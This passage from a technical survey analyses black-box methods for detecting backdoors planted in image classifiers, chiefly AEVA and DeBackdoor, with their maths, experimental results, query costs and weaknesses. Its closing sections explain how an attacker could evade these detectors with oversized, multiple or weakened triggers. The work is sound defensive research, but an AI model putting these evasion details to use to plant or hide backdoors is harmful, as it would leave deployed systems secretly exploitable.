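The estimate comes from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which describes a way to create adversarial examples from labels alone. It first needs an image on the boundary. Let x be a clean image from another class and x_t a clean image of the tested class t. AEVA blends them:

x ← (1 − α) · x + α · x_t

At α = 0 the input is the original image and at α = 1 it is x_t, so the predicted label has to change somewhere in between. A binary search finds where it changes. If the model predicts t at α = 0.5 but not at 0.25, the next query is at 0.375. With the precision that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend, the search takes 18 queries for a 32 × 32 colour image.

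The inspector then adds N small random perturbations uᵢ to the boundary image, one at a time. Let Sᵢ be +1 if the model answers "t" and −1 if it answers anything else, and let S̄ be the average of these values. The estimated direction of the gradient is

(1/N) · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄) · uᵢ

For example, suppose four perturbations change one pixel by +1, +1, −1 and −1, in arbitrary units. If the answers are +1, +1, −1 and +1, then S̄ is 0.5 and the estimate for this pixel is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Brightening the pixel therefore seems to move the image towards class t. Far from the boundary, all four answers would be −1, so S̄ would also be −1 and the estimate would be zero.

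The image has to be very close to the boundary for this to work. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a random step barely moves the image towards or away from the boundary. If the binary search stops too early, nearly all the perturbed copies end up on the same side, and their labels give little information about the gradient.

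Guo and colleagues use 200 perturbations per estimate. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(2N/(πd)), where N is the number of perturbations and d is the number of pixel values. This gives about 0.2 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.1 for a 64 × 64 one. An estimate from scores has a similarity of about √(N/d), so once an image is on the boundary, an inspector who sees only labels needs about 1.6 times as many queries for the same accuracy. Bringing every image to the boundary separately and keeping it there adds more work than these extra queries.

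### From a trigger to an adversarial perturbation

AEVA's theory tries to connect these perturbations with the trigger search in Neural Cleanse. Stamping an image with mask m and pattern p can be written as

(1 − m) · x + m · p = x + μ − m · x

where μ = m · p. Without the last term, this is just the image plus a fixed perturbation μ. Since pixel values are at most 1, dropping the term changes the loss by at most C · ‖m‖₁, where C is an upper limit on how fast the loss can change with any one pixel value. If every mask value is 0 or 1, ‖m‖₁ is also the number of non-zero values in μ, written ‖μ‖₀. This gives

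backdoor loss ≤ (average over clean images of) ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + C · ‖μ‖₀

The right-hand side is an adversarial objective plus a penalty for changing many pixels. Minimizing a count of pixels is computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues replace it with the L1 norm, the total size of the changes, and minimize

Σ ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ · ‖μ‖₁

The inequality gives only weak support for the method because C has to be large in a backdoored model. A working trigger lowers the loss from a high value to nearly zero by changing only the masked pixels. By the definition of C, that drop cannot exceed C · ‖m‖₁, so the penalty in the bound is at least as large as the drop. For a real trigger, the bound then guarantees little more than that stamping the image does not raise the loss.

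The equality between ‖m‖₁ and ‖μ‖₀ also fails for black pixels. A black square has p = 0, so μ is zero everywhere, and adding μ to an image leaves the image unchanged.

The formula has one μ for all images, as in Neural Cleanse, but the published algorithm finds a new μ for each image. An image can have a small adversarial perturbation in any model, backdoored or not, so AEVA also depends on the claim that perturbations towards a backdoor's target class have an unusual shape.

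### Why the changes should concentrate on the trigger

Guo and colleagues prove a version of this claim for two simple kinds of model. The first is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. They train it by least squares on a fixed set of ordinary images and a growing number of poisoned ones. Every poisoned image has the same trigger and label, so the trigger's pixels predict that label perfectly, while the other pixels vary from image to image. As the number of poisoned images goes to infinity, the share of the total weight on pixels outside the trigger goes to zero.

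In a linear model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is always proportional to the weights, so gradient descent from μ = 0 changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If three ordinary pixels have weights of 0.1 and a trigger pixel has a weight of 2, the trigger pixel gets 2 / 2.3, or 87%, of the total change. The proof leaves out the L1 penalty, which would probably concentrate the change further.

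The limit is unrealistic because a backdoored model has to classify ordinary images well to escape notice, and a linear model with no weight outside the trigger cannot classify them at all. In the experiments, only about 10% of the training images were poisoned.

The second model is kernel regression, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of training images, giving more weight to similar ones. For this model, the *expected* perturbation outside the trigger goes to zero as the number of poisoned images grows. Individual perturbations can still be large, because positive and negative changes can cancel in the average. In one case covered by the proof, each perturbation moves every ordinary pixel to its average value across images. This brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones, so the average change is zero. AEVA looks for a peak in individual perturbations, so the result does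 not guarantee that it will find one.

Guo and colleagues chose kernel regression because research has shown that infinitely wide neural networks behave like a kernel method. They acknowledge that their result does not directly cover deep networks. Real networks have finite width, and the proof uses a particular kernel, which measures similarity by the distance between pixel values. The result makes concentration plausible in a deep network, but it does not show that concentration must happen or how much poisoned data it would take.

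The evidence for deep networks is therefore empirical. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger, which covers 1.6% of the image, and the attack succeeded 99.87% of the time. Perturbations towards the target class had a sharp peak, which they call the "adversarial singularity phenomenon", while those towards an uninfected class were spread out. They show similar peaks for four kinds of attack on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but they chose these examples from models that AEVA had classified correctly.

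### From perturbations to a suspicious class

To test a class t, AEVA goes through the following steps:

1. Take a clean image from another class and blend it with an image of class t until it lies on the boundary.
2. Estimate the gradient from 200 labels and use it to look for a smaller perturbation that still produces class t.
3. Divide the perturbation by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values add up to 1, and record the largest value. This is the image's adversarial peak.
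4. Repeat this for all 40 images of the source class and keep the highest peak, called the global adversarial peak.
5. Add up the global adversarial peaks of all the source classes to get the score for class t.

After scoring every class, AEVA applies the MAD test to the scores and flags classes with an anomaly index above 4. It looks for unusually large scores, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small masks.

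The second step is the least clear. For the complete procedure, Guo and colleagues refer to *HopSkipJumpAttack*, which repeatedly moves the image along the estimated gradient, halving the step until the model predicts "t", and then uses binary search to move the image back towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. That attack minimises either the Euclidean size of the perturbation or its largest single change, and minimising either does not favour changing only a few pixels. For the L1 penalty, AEVA divides the estimated gradient by its L1 norm. This changes the length of the step but does not remove small values, so it is unclear how the method enforces sparsity.

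The instructions for the released code, *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), include the output for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Rounded to three decimals, the ten scores are:

0.145, 0.082, 0.061, 0.065, 0.062, 0.065, 0.053, 0.069, 0.093, 0.074

The median is 0.067 and the scaled MAD is 0.0093. The first class therefore has an anomaly index of 0.078 / 0.0093, or about 8.4, and AEVA correctly flags it. The ninth class, at 0.093, has an index of 2.7. With Neural Cleanse's cutoff of 2, the test would have flagged this uninfected class too.

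Guo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 4 using a separate set of backdoored and clean models. An inspector with a single model has no such set and would have to assume that 4 also works for that model. The same cutoff worked across three datasets and five network architectures, which is encouraging, but all the models came from the same training setup.

AEVA returns a suspicious class and maps of where the perturbations are largest, but not a tested trigger. It does not check whether a change found for one image also works on others, and Guo and colleagues do not report how closely the maps match the real triggers. An inspector would have to turn a map into a patch and try it on other images before confirming the result or using the patch to reject triggered inputs, as with B3D.

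### Why AEVA takes the highest of many peaks

Not every image produces a clear peak. Guo and colleagues computed 1,000 perturbations towards the target class and 1,000 towards uninfected classes. About 47% of the peaks for the target class were no higher than the highest peak for uninfected classes. They suggest that the model is easily made to misclassify some images, so the perturbations for those images do not need the trigger's pixels.

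This is the reason for taking the maximum. Let T be the highest peak for uninfected classes. If each image has a 47% chance of staying below T, the chance that six images all do is

0.47⁶ ≈ 0.01

so six images should reveal the target class 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, which is doubtful for images from the same class. Planes photographed against a blue sky, for example, may all be easy to turn into birds without the trigger. If images from the same class always behaved alike, six of them would fail 47% of the time, the same rate as one. AEVA partly avoids this problem by adding up the results from several source classes.

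The calculation also treats T as fixed, although AEVA takes the maximum peak for uninfected classes too. On CIFAR-10, testing one class uses 360 images, so the nine uninfected classes produce 3,240 peaks. If these came from the same distribution as the original 1,000, the highest would have a 76% chance (3,240 / 4,240) of exceeding T. Guo and colleagues point out that the target class has some very high peaks, so T could be raised, but then more images would be needed.

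The test results confirm that a 99% detection rate is too optimistic. According to the formula, a miss would be practically impossible with 40 images per source class, but AEVA misjudged 8 of the 60 CIFAR-10 models with the simplest kind of backdoor, either missing the target class or flagging another class.

### Tests on 1,440 models

Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size but 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels). For each dataset, they used four attacks to make 60 backdoored models each. BadNets, the simplest, is ordinary data poisoning with a 4 × 4 square. The watermark attack blends in a square of the same size at 10% strength. The other two are a clean-label attack and one with a nearly invisible trigger.

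They compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, which both use the model's weights.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models AEVA judged correctly | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean models AEVA judged correctly | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| AUROC on BadNets, AEVA | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| AUROC on BadNets, Neural Cleanse | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| AUROC on BadNets, DL-TND | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

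The first row is a strict count, so extra flagged classes are errors.

Across twelve combinations of dataset and attack, AEVA's AUROC was higher than Neural Cleanse's in six, lower in five and equal in one. This is a strong result for a method that uses only predicted labels. DL-TND, which uses the model's weights, had a higher AUROC than AEVA in all twelve, so access to the weights still helps if the inspector uses it well. The experiments did not include B3D, which uses the model's output scores, so they do not show how much accuracy AEVA loses by using only labels.

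AEVA did worst on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that ten classes are a small sample for an outlier test. Another is that each score is a sum over only nine source classes, compared with 199 on TinyImageNet, so one atypical class has more influence.

The design also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. If it worked on only one source class, only one term in the sum would be unusually high. Popovic and colleagues list this assumption and the focus on patch triggers as limitations of both AEVA and B3D.

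### Larger triggers and more of them

A large trigger weakens the signal because AEVA measures the highest single value in a perturbation whose values add up to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the trigger, each pixel gets about 6% of the total in a 4 × 4 trigger but only about 0.5% in a 14 × 14 trigger.

On TinyImageNet, Guo and colleagues report accuracy of at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 × 14 pixels and say that AEVA cannot identify the target class when triggers are large. A 14 × 14 trigger covers about 5% of a TinyImageNet image, whereas the limit for Neural Cleanse on GTSRB was about 19% of the image. Guo and colleagues consider large triggers impractical because people would notice them, but this argument is weak for systems that process images automatically, since people may never look at the images.

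Several triggers for the same class cause a similar problem, since the perturbation can be divided among them. With two 4 × 4 triggers, AEVA classified 81.7% of 60 TinyImageNet models correctly, but with three the figure fell to 48.3%. Adding up the five largest values in each perturbation, instead of taking only the largest, raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%. Guo and colleagues report that this change did not affect accuracy on clean models. The change should also help with single triggers that cover more pixels, but they did not report testing this.

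Trigger shape matters less. AEVA detected all ten CIFAR-10 models that had three scattered, non-compact triggers for one class, and it correctly classified 90% to 93% of TinyImageNet models in tests of three other trigger shapes.

An attacker can also give several classes their own backdoors. On CIFAR-10, AEVA's accuracy was at least 78.3% with fewer than three infected classes and declined with three or more, partly because infected classes mask one another in the outlier test, as they do with Neural Cleanse.

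Guo and colleagues argue that infecting many classes makes the attack easier to notice because it reduces ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet, infecting more than 14 of the 200 classes lowered it by about three percentage points. A buyer would notice this only if they knew how accurate a clean model should be. On a task with ten classes, an attacker needs fewer backdoors, so the loss may be smaller.

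Guo and colleagues treat faint triggers that cover the whole image as a separate case. Such a trigger changes every pixel only slightly, so a model that responds to it should also be sensitive to other small changes. To test this, they added weak random noise to ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In models with a whole-image trigger at 10% strength, 67.8% of the images switched to the target class, while in clean models the noise caused only 0.2% to be misclassified. This could serve as an additional check that needs one query per noisy image. The effect was much weaker for smaller triggers, at 6.4% for a 16 × 16 square and 1.4% for a 4 × 4 one. They did not measure how often the check would wrongly flag clean models.

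### Fewer images and missing classes

AEVA needs about 32 images per class to perform best on TinyImageNet, so the 40 used in the main tests can't be reduced much. This fits the sampling argument, since fewer images mean fewer chances to see a high peak.

Having images from most source classes is less important. AEVA still detected most BadNets backdoors when Guo and colleagues used images from only eight of the 200 TinyImageNet classes. With few source classes, the anomaly indices are lower, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a backdoor. The inspector still needs at least one image that the model assigns to each tested class, because the binary search has to end in that class.

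### The number of queries

On CIFAR-10, AEVA tests ten classes, each with 40 images from nine source classes, for a total of 3,600 perturbations. At 200 queries per gradient estimate, a single step on each one takes

10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries

The first binary search adds about 65,000 queries at the precision given earlier. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's image-recognition API allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the 720,000 queries would take nearly seven hours.

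The true total is probably much higher, because one gradient step is rarely enough. Guo and colleagues do not report how many steps they used. In the *HopSkipJumpAttack* experiments on CIFAR-10, it took 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image to find a perturbation that pushed the image into a chosen class and was about as small as one found with full access to the model. For 3,600 images, that would be 18 to 36 million queries, or one to two weeks at Google's limit. The earlier B3D example, which also assumed its settings, came to 32 million queries.

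The instructions for the released code confirm that the program goes through all ten classes and uses 40 samples by default, but they don't give the number of steps or specify whether the 40 samples are for each source class. The paper's algorithm processes a separate batch of 40 samples for each source class. If 40 were instead the total for each tested class, one step would take only 80,000 queries.

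The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of classes because every class is paired with every other. One step takes about 79 million queries on CIFAR-100 and 318 million on TinyImageNet. At 1,800 requests per minute, the TinyImageNet queries would take about four months. Using only eight source classes would reduce them to about 13 million, so the result with missing classes is useful even to an inspector who has all the images.

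As with B3D, an API provider might notice the inspection and block it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that a system may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. AEVA sends 200 nearly identical copies of an image for each gradient estimate. The provider would have difficulty telling these queries apart from an attack because attackers use the same procedure.

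## DeBackdoor searches trigger templates by simulated annealing

Like B3D, DeBackdoor needs the probability of every class and some clean images. The inspector chooses a template that describes one kind of trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a slight warp of the whole image, and DeBackdoor searches only for triggers of that kind. It makes a small random change to a candidate trigger, queries the model to see whether the trigger now works better, and repeats this thousands of times, whereas B3D estimates a gradient. If DeBackdoor finds a trigger that works on more than 95% of the images, the inspector treats the model as backdoored.

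### An earlier search over squares and photo filters

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler template search on TrojAI models that classify synthetic traffic signs. Half of the models had a backdoor, triggered by either a single-colour polygon on the sign or an Instagram filter, which changes the colours of the whole picture.

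To decide what to search for, DeBackdoor changed one property of the real polygon triggers at a time. A trigger's success rate stayed at 100% when the polygon moved and between 80% and 100% when its shape changed. Changing the colour or size could reduce it to 0%. According to the paper, rotation also matters little, but its table gives rotation the same range as colour and size, 0% to 100%.

The search therefore stamps a plain square at the centre of one or more quarters of the image, in nine sizes and in random colours, and counts how many of these candidates change the model's predictions with high confidence. One random colour exposed a backdoored model 54% of the time. If the colours were independent, at least one of four would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.46⁴, or about 96%. Accuracy peaked at four colours and then fell as false positives accumulated, because each extra colour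 is another chance to flag a clean model.

If no square works, the program tries five Instagram filters. The attackers had used the same five, so in this part of the test the program only had to pick the right one from a complete list.

The method is black-box but not data-free. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training images, but TrojAI supplies 10 or 20 example images per class, made in the same way as the training images. The search stamps candidate triggers on these examples.

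Their main result is an AUROC of 0.93. It was 0.94 and 0.96 on two groups of 100 models from the public training set, and 0.90 on 288 test models. Most errors were misclassifications of clean models that responded to the candidates almost exactly as backdoored models did. DeBackdoor has the same problem on one dataset.

### A smoothed success rate

Zhang and colleagues' search draws its colours at random, so a colour that nearly works does not influence which one comes next. DeBackdoor builds each candidate from an earlier one, so it needs a score that reacts to small improvements, which the ordinary attack success rate usually misses. Popovic and colleagues replace that rate with a smoothed version. For a stamped image x′ and a target class t, they compute the margin

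δ = σ_t(x′) − (the highest σ_i(x′) among the other classes)

where σ_i is the probability the model gives to class i. The margin is positive when the model predicts t. The continuous attack success rate (cASR) over b clean images is

cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Suppose the target class is "yield", and the model gives a stamped image a 30% probability of "yield" and 45% of "stop", so δ is −0.15. A slightly better trigger changes these to 36% and 42%, so δ is −0.06. The model still predicts "stop", so the ordinary success rate counts the image as a failure both times. But with λ = 0.6, the image's contribution to cASR rises from 0.478 to 0.491.

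The parameter λ controls how sharply the score changes around a margin of zero. At λ = 0, every image contributes 0.5 regardless of the trigger. As λ grows, each contribution approaches 0 or 1, and cASR approaches the ordinary success rate. At λ = 100, both triggers in the example would score almost zero, so their scores would not guide the search.

Popovic and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.6, but at that value the formula as printed cannot produce the scores they report, which go up to 99.9%, or reach their cutoff of 95%. The margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and even a perfect trigger would score only 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. They may have computed the margin from logits, which have no upper limit, or used the ordinary success rate for the final score.

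Using logits would require no more access, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An image would then contribute 0.95 once the target class was about 135 times as probable as the runner-up.

### Accepting some worse triggers

The simplest random search is hill climbing, which accepts a change only if it raises the score. It can easily get stuck. Suppose a patch in the top left corner works on 40% of the images, while the attacker's patch is in the bottom right. If every small change to the first patch lowers its score, hill climbing never leaves that corner.

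Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse trigger, often at the start of the search and almost never at the end. Each step goes as follows:

1. Make a random change to the current trigger. For a patch, this means changing the colour of a pixel, moving the patch or altering its shape.
2. Stamp the new trigger on the clean images, query the model and compute cASR.
3. If the score rose, keep the new trigger. If it fell, keep the new trigger with a probability p that depends on a "temperature" T, and otherwise go back to the old one.

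At step k out of s, the temperature is

T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where ε controls how fast it drops. In the standard form of simulated annealing, p = e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and is negative for a worse trigger. Take a search of 10,000 steps with ε = 100, a value chosen only for illustration. At step 100, T is about 0.49, and the search accepts a drop of 0.02 in the score 96% of the time. At step 5,000 it accepts the same drop 13% of the time, and by step 9,000 practically never.

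Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing finds the best solution if it runs for long enough. The classical proofs require the temperature at step k to fall slowly, in proportion to 1/log k. DeBackdoor's temperature falls roughly as 1/k and reaches zero at the last step, so the guarantee does not apply. If the search finds no trigger, that is evidence, but not proof, that the model has no trigger of that kind.

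### Four templates

The template determines what the random changes can alter. Popovic and colleagues describe four:

- A patch overwrites a connected group of pixels. The search varies its location, size, shape and colours, up to a size limit that the inspector sets.
- A blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The search varies the pattern and its strength at each pixel.
- A warp shifts the pixels slightly, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it. An attack called WaNet defines the shifts with a small grid of random numbers, two for each grid point, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. DeBackdoor tries grids from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, so it has to find only 18 to 72 numbers.
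- Faint noise covers an attack called LIRA, which trains a second network to produce a different noise pattern for every image. DeBackdoor looks for one fixed pattern, using the blend template with a tighter limit on its strength.

A fixed pattern can't reproduce LIRA's image-specific triggers, but it doesn't need to, because Popovic and colleagues found that a model trained on such triggers also learns some patterns that work on any image, as a by-product. They also tested backdoors that use photo filters as triggers and list filters among the templates, but they describe the search for filters in less detail.

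### A rule that judges each class separately

DeBackdoor runs one search per class and flags the model if any resulting trigger scores above 95%. The reasoning is that most attackers want a trigger that works at least this often, so a backdoored model should contain one. Because each class is judged against a fixed threshold, a backdoor in one class cannot hide a backdoor in another, as it can in the outlier tests of Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA.

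The default search uses 32 clean images, which makes the cutoff coarse. If the final score is the ordinary success rate, a trigger still meets the cutoff if it fails on one image (96.9%), but not if it fails on two (93.8%). A search that tries thousands of candidates on the same 32 images may also find a pattern that works mainly on those images. An inspector with more clean images should test the finished trigger on them before rejecting the model.

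Some attackers use one trigger to send each class to a different target, for example every class to the next one. No trigger then sends all images to the same class, so the usual search would find nothing. DeBackdoor instead runs a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. This takes 90 searches instead of 10 for a model with ten classes, and 1,806 instead of 43 for GTSRB.

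The next table gives the average scores in percent for warp and noise attacks, with clean models before the slash and backdoored ones after it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, one target | 28.8 / 99.9 | 46.9 / 99.8 | 48.1 / 99.9 |
| Warp, a target for each class | 28.8 / 97.8 | 46.9 / 99.7 | 48.1 / 99.5 |
| Noise, one target | 15.8 / 75.0 | 10.2 / 93.4 | 16.0 / 98.6 |
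| Noise, a target for each class | 15.8 / 67.8 | 10.2 / 59.3 | 16.0 / 97.5 |

The AUROC was 1.00 in all twelve cases, so every backdoored model scored above every clean one. But in four of the six noise cases, the average backdoored model scored below 95%, and the standard cutoff would miss many of them. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff when a template only approximates the attack. To do that safely, the inspector would need to know how clean models score with that template, but in this setting they have only the model they are inspecting.

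The clean scores are identical for one target and for many, so Popovic and colleagues probably reused them. A search over pairs should give clean models higher scores, because turning only deer into horses is easier than turning nine kinds of picture into horses, and because the final score is the highest of 90 results instead of 10. The table therefore gives little evidence about false alarms in the pairwise search.

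The tests of backdoors that work on a single source class are more informative, since these backdoors presumably need the same kind of search. DeBackdoor detected between 74% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset and trigger, with at most 4% false positives. The results were weakest for blend and filter triggers on GTSRB.

### Patches that redraw a digit

The main test used models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition with a standard set of clean and backdoored models. The models included small networks for MNIST, larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for GTSRB. The triggers were patches and blends. The backdoors were hard to spot in the weights because the attacks fine-tuned clean models and added penalties that kept the backdoored models statistically similar to clean ones.

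DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 for both kinds of trigger on every dataset, except for patches on MNIST, where it was 0.9. It also identified the right target class in 94.4% of the MNIST models backdoored with patches and in every other backdoored model.

The recovered triggers rarely looked like the real ones. Popovic and colleagues compared their textures by cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match. The similarity was between 0.02 and 0.04 on the three colour datasets, only slightly higher than for a random texture, and 0.84 on MNIST. The recovered triggers usually worked better than the attacker's. The search scores triggers only by their success, and it limits their size but, unlike Neural Cleanse, doesn't penalize it.

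This explains the failure on MNIST. Some of the challenge's patches measured 10 × 10 pixels, so the limit had to allow patches that cover 13% of a 28 × 28 image. A patch that large in the centre can cover much of the digit and draw parts of another. Popovic and colleagues found that the triggers for clean models clustered in the centre, where the digits are, and had a success rate approaching 100%. Every wrong target that DeBackdoor reported was the digit 8, which is apparently the easiest to draw over the others.

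In clean models, the best trigger also led unusually often to class 75 on CIFAR-100 and class 11 on GTSRB. But those triggers scored lower than the ones in backdoored models, so they caused no errors. On a separate set of MNIST models, DeBackdoor detected every patch backdoor without any false positives, so simple digit images alone do not cause the failure.

The size limit is therefore hard to choose when the inspector doesn't know how large the trigger is. If the limit is too low, the search cannot reproduce a large trigger, and if it is too high, clean models fail the test. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured this trade-off on an early TrojAI round with ABS, a scanner that uses the model's weights. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With the limit set to 3,200 so that ABS could find all of them, ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 clean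 models.

### Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm

Liu and colleagues consider such natural triggers, which work in models nobody tampered with, to be false alarms. In one clean ImageNet model, a 25 × 25 pixel patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. They argue that any model that separates two similar birds will have a weakness like this, so the vendor is not to blame. In the extreme case, pasting a picture of one class over 80% of a picture of another will change the prediction of any good classifier.

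Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as well as a planted one. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one model classify 94% of the ImageNet validation images as the target class. The planted trigger they compared it with was five times as large.

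Tao and colleagues do require that a person still recognize the original class after the trigger is in place. A hummingbird with a small beak pasted in the corner meets this condition. On MNIST, however, a patch can turn a 3 into an 8, and a model that then outputs 8 is correct. On either view, then, DeBackdoor's alarms on clean MNIST models are false when the patch rewrites the digit.

In other cases, no test of the model alone can show whether someone planted the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could produce the same model. Tennis balls work as a trigger on ImageNet without any tampering. Khaddaj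 and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the trigger or the data.

DeBackdoor assumes that a planted trigger is more reliable than a natural one of the same size. Reese and colleagues provide some support for this from a later TrojAI round. They optimized patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign models and found that large patches often worked on both. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign were much less reliable. Apart from those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while TrojAI's own triggers almost always worked.

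A 95% cutoff would exclude all of these small natural patches and, narrowly, Tao and colleagues' 94% patch. But they also found natural triggers, designed for a single source class, that worked every time. The cutoff therefore gives less protection against them when DeBackdoor searches pair by pair.

A developer who wants to put a sign reader in a car should care about a small natural trigger, since a sticker could exploit it even if nobody planned it. But finding such a trigger is poor evidence that the vendor planted a backdoor. DeBackdoor returns the trigger, so the developer can at least look at the stamped images and discard any trigger that merely redraws the object.

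Going further generally requires access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues' method compares the internal features that a trigger activates with those that distinguish the two classes, and treats the trigger as natural if the two sets of features largely overlap. It removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

Some developers plant a secret trigger without malice, as a watermark that lets them later prove the model is theirs. DeBackdoor may flag these models too, and the inspector would have to ask the vendor what the trigger is for.

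### Images, steps and queries

Popovic and colleagues tuned the number of images, the number of steps and λ on a subset of the challenge models. The search did so well that they had to weaken it to see any differences, using too few steps when testing the number of images and λ, and too few images when testing the number of steps. They settled on 32 images, 10,000 steps and λ = 0.6, although 1,000 steps were enough for warps and faint noise. The tuning models came from the same collection as the main test, so the published results may be slightly better than an inspector would get on other models.

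The 32 images are the total across all classes, so a search on GTSRB, which has 43 sign classes, needs fewer than one image per class on average. A search over pairs of classes needs more images, because it uses images from one source class at a time.

On one graphics card, a patch search took about 60 seconds per class for a GTSRB transformer, 66 for a CIFAR-10 network and 16 for a small MNIST network. Testing all 43 GTSRB classes for patches would take about 43 minutes. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect must also run the other templates. Blends took another 49 seconds per class, warps 15 and noise 5, which brings the total for all 43 classes to about 92 minutes. The searches for different classes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

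Each step tests one new trigger on 32 images, so a patch search takes

32 × 10,000 = 320,000 queries per class

or about 13.8 million for the 43 classes of GTSRB. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute, this would take more than five days. The calculation assumes that the program stores the current trigger's score. The published algorithm computes it again at every step, which would double the number of queries for no benefit as long as the 32 images stay the same.

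Running all four templates would take about 34 million queries if the warp search spends 1,000 steps on each of its four grid sizes. The pairwise search for patches on GTSRB alone would take 578 million queries, because it needs 1,806 searches of 320,000 queries each. Stopping as soon as one trigger passes the cutoff would save queries only on backdoored models, because a clean model has to go through every search.

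### Triggers that fit no template

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which scans for a list of known threats. If an attacker invents a new kind of trigger, DeBackdoor may miss it until someone writes a matching template. *BEAGLE* (2023) uses TrojAI models and the WaNet attack to illustrate how an inversion method that works well against one kind of trigger can fail against another. It builds new scanners from examples of real attacks, but an inspector checking a model before use normally has no triggered images to learn from.

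DeBackdoor detected some attacks for which it had no specific template. In one, the attacker gives each of several models a patch that works only in a particular position. In another, a network generates many different patches and places them at random, and the attack has several target classes. The ordinary patch template was enough to detect both. This is fairly weak evidence that the templates generalize, because both attacks use patches.

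The LIRA results are better evidence because DeBackdoor detected the backdoor with a single noise pattern, even though LIRA uses a different pattern for every image. The poor fit led to low scores on CIFAR-10. DeBackdoor also detected every model with a backdoor that makes it misclassify rams only when they stand in a green meadow, and it flagged no clean models in that test. Popovic and colleagues do not explain which template found this backdoor, but a blend that tints the picture green might be enough.

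None of these attackers was trying to evade DeBackdoor. An attacker who knew the templates could choose as the trigger an everyday object such as a hat, which varies in shape and position, or a patch larger than the inspector's limit. They could also weaken the backdoor so that it works only 80% of the time, which is below the cutoff. The inspector could respond with more templates, larger limits and a lower cutoff, but more templates require more queries, and all three changes make the inspector more likely to flag a clean model.

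## What each relaxed assumption costs in accuracy, queries and time

Results for a single detector can vary between papers by more than the differences we want to measure, so subtracting a black-box method's accuracy in one paper from Neural Cleanse's accuracy in another is not a reliable way to measure the effect of relaxing an assumption. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) reports an AUROC of 1.00 on TinyImageNet models for MM-BD, the data-free detector that looks for an unusually large margin. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.72 for it on ResNet-18 models trained on the same images.

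The two groups used different models and attacks, with Huang and colleagues including warping attacks, for example. Hussein and colleagues also found that MM-BD's default of 300 optimization steps was too few for their models, so they ran it until it converged. The scoring seems to differ too. Every individual MM-BD result in Huang and colleagues' main tables is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that they computed AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts on 30 models instead of from MM-BD's scores. Using verdicts usually lowers AUROC.

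The definition of a correct answer can matter just as much. Neural Cleanse scored 100% on a set of GTSRB models, but 72% on the same models when extra flagged classes counted as errors. To measure the effect of relaxing an assumption, we need tests that keep the models, triggers and scoring rule the same.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Dong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, B3D and B3D-SS on the same 772 models, in four sets. The first four rows of this table show the results pooled across the sets. Strict accuracy again counts any extra flagged class as an error.

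| Assumption dropped | Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Neural Cleanse, then B3D | Reported accuracy | 97.3% | 97.5% |
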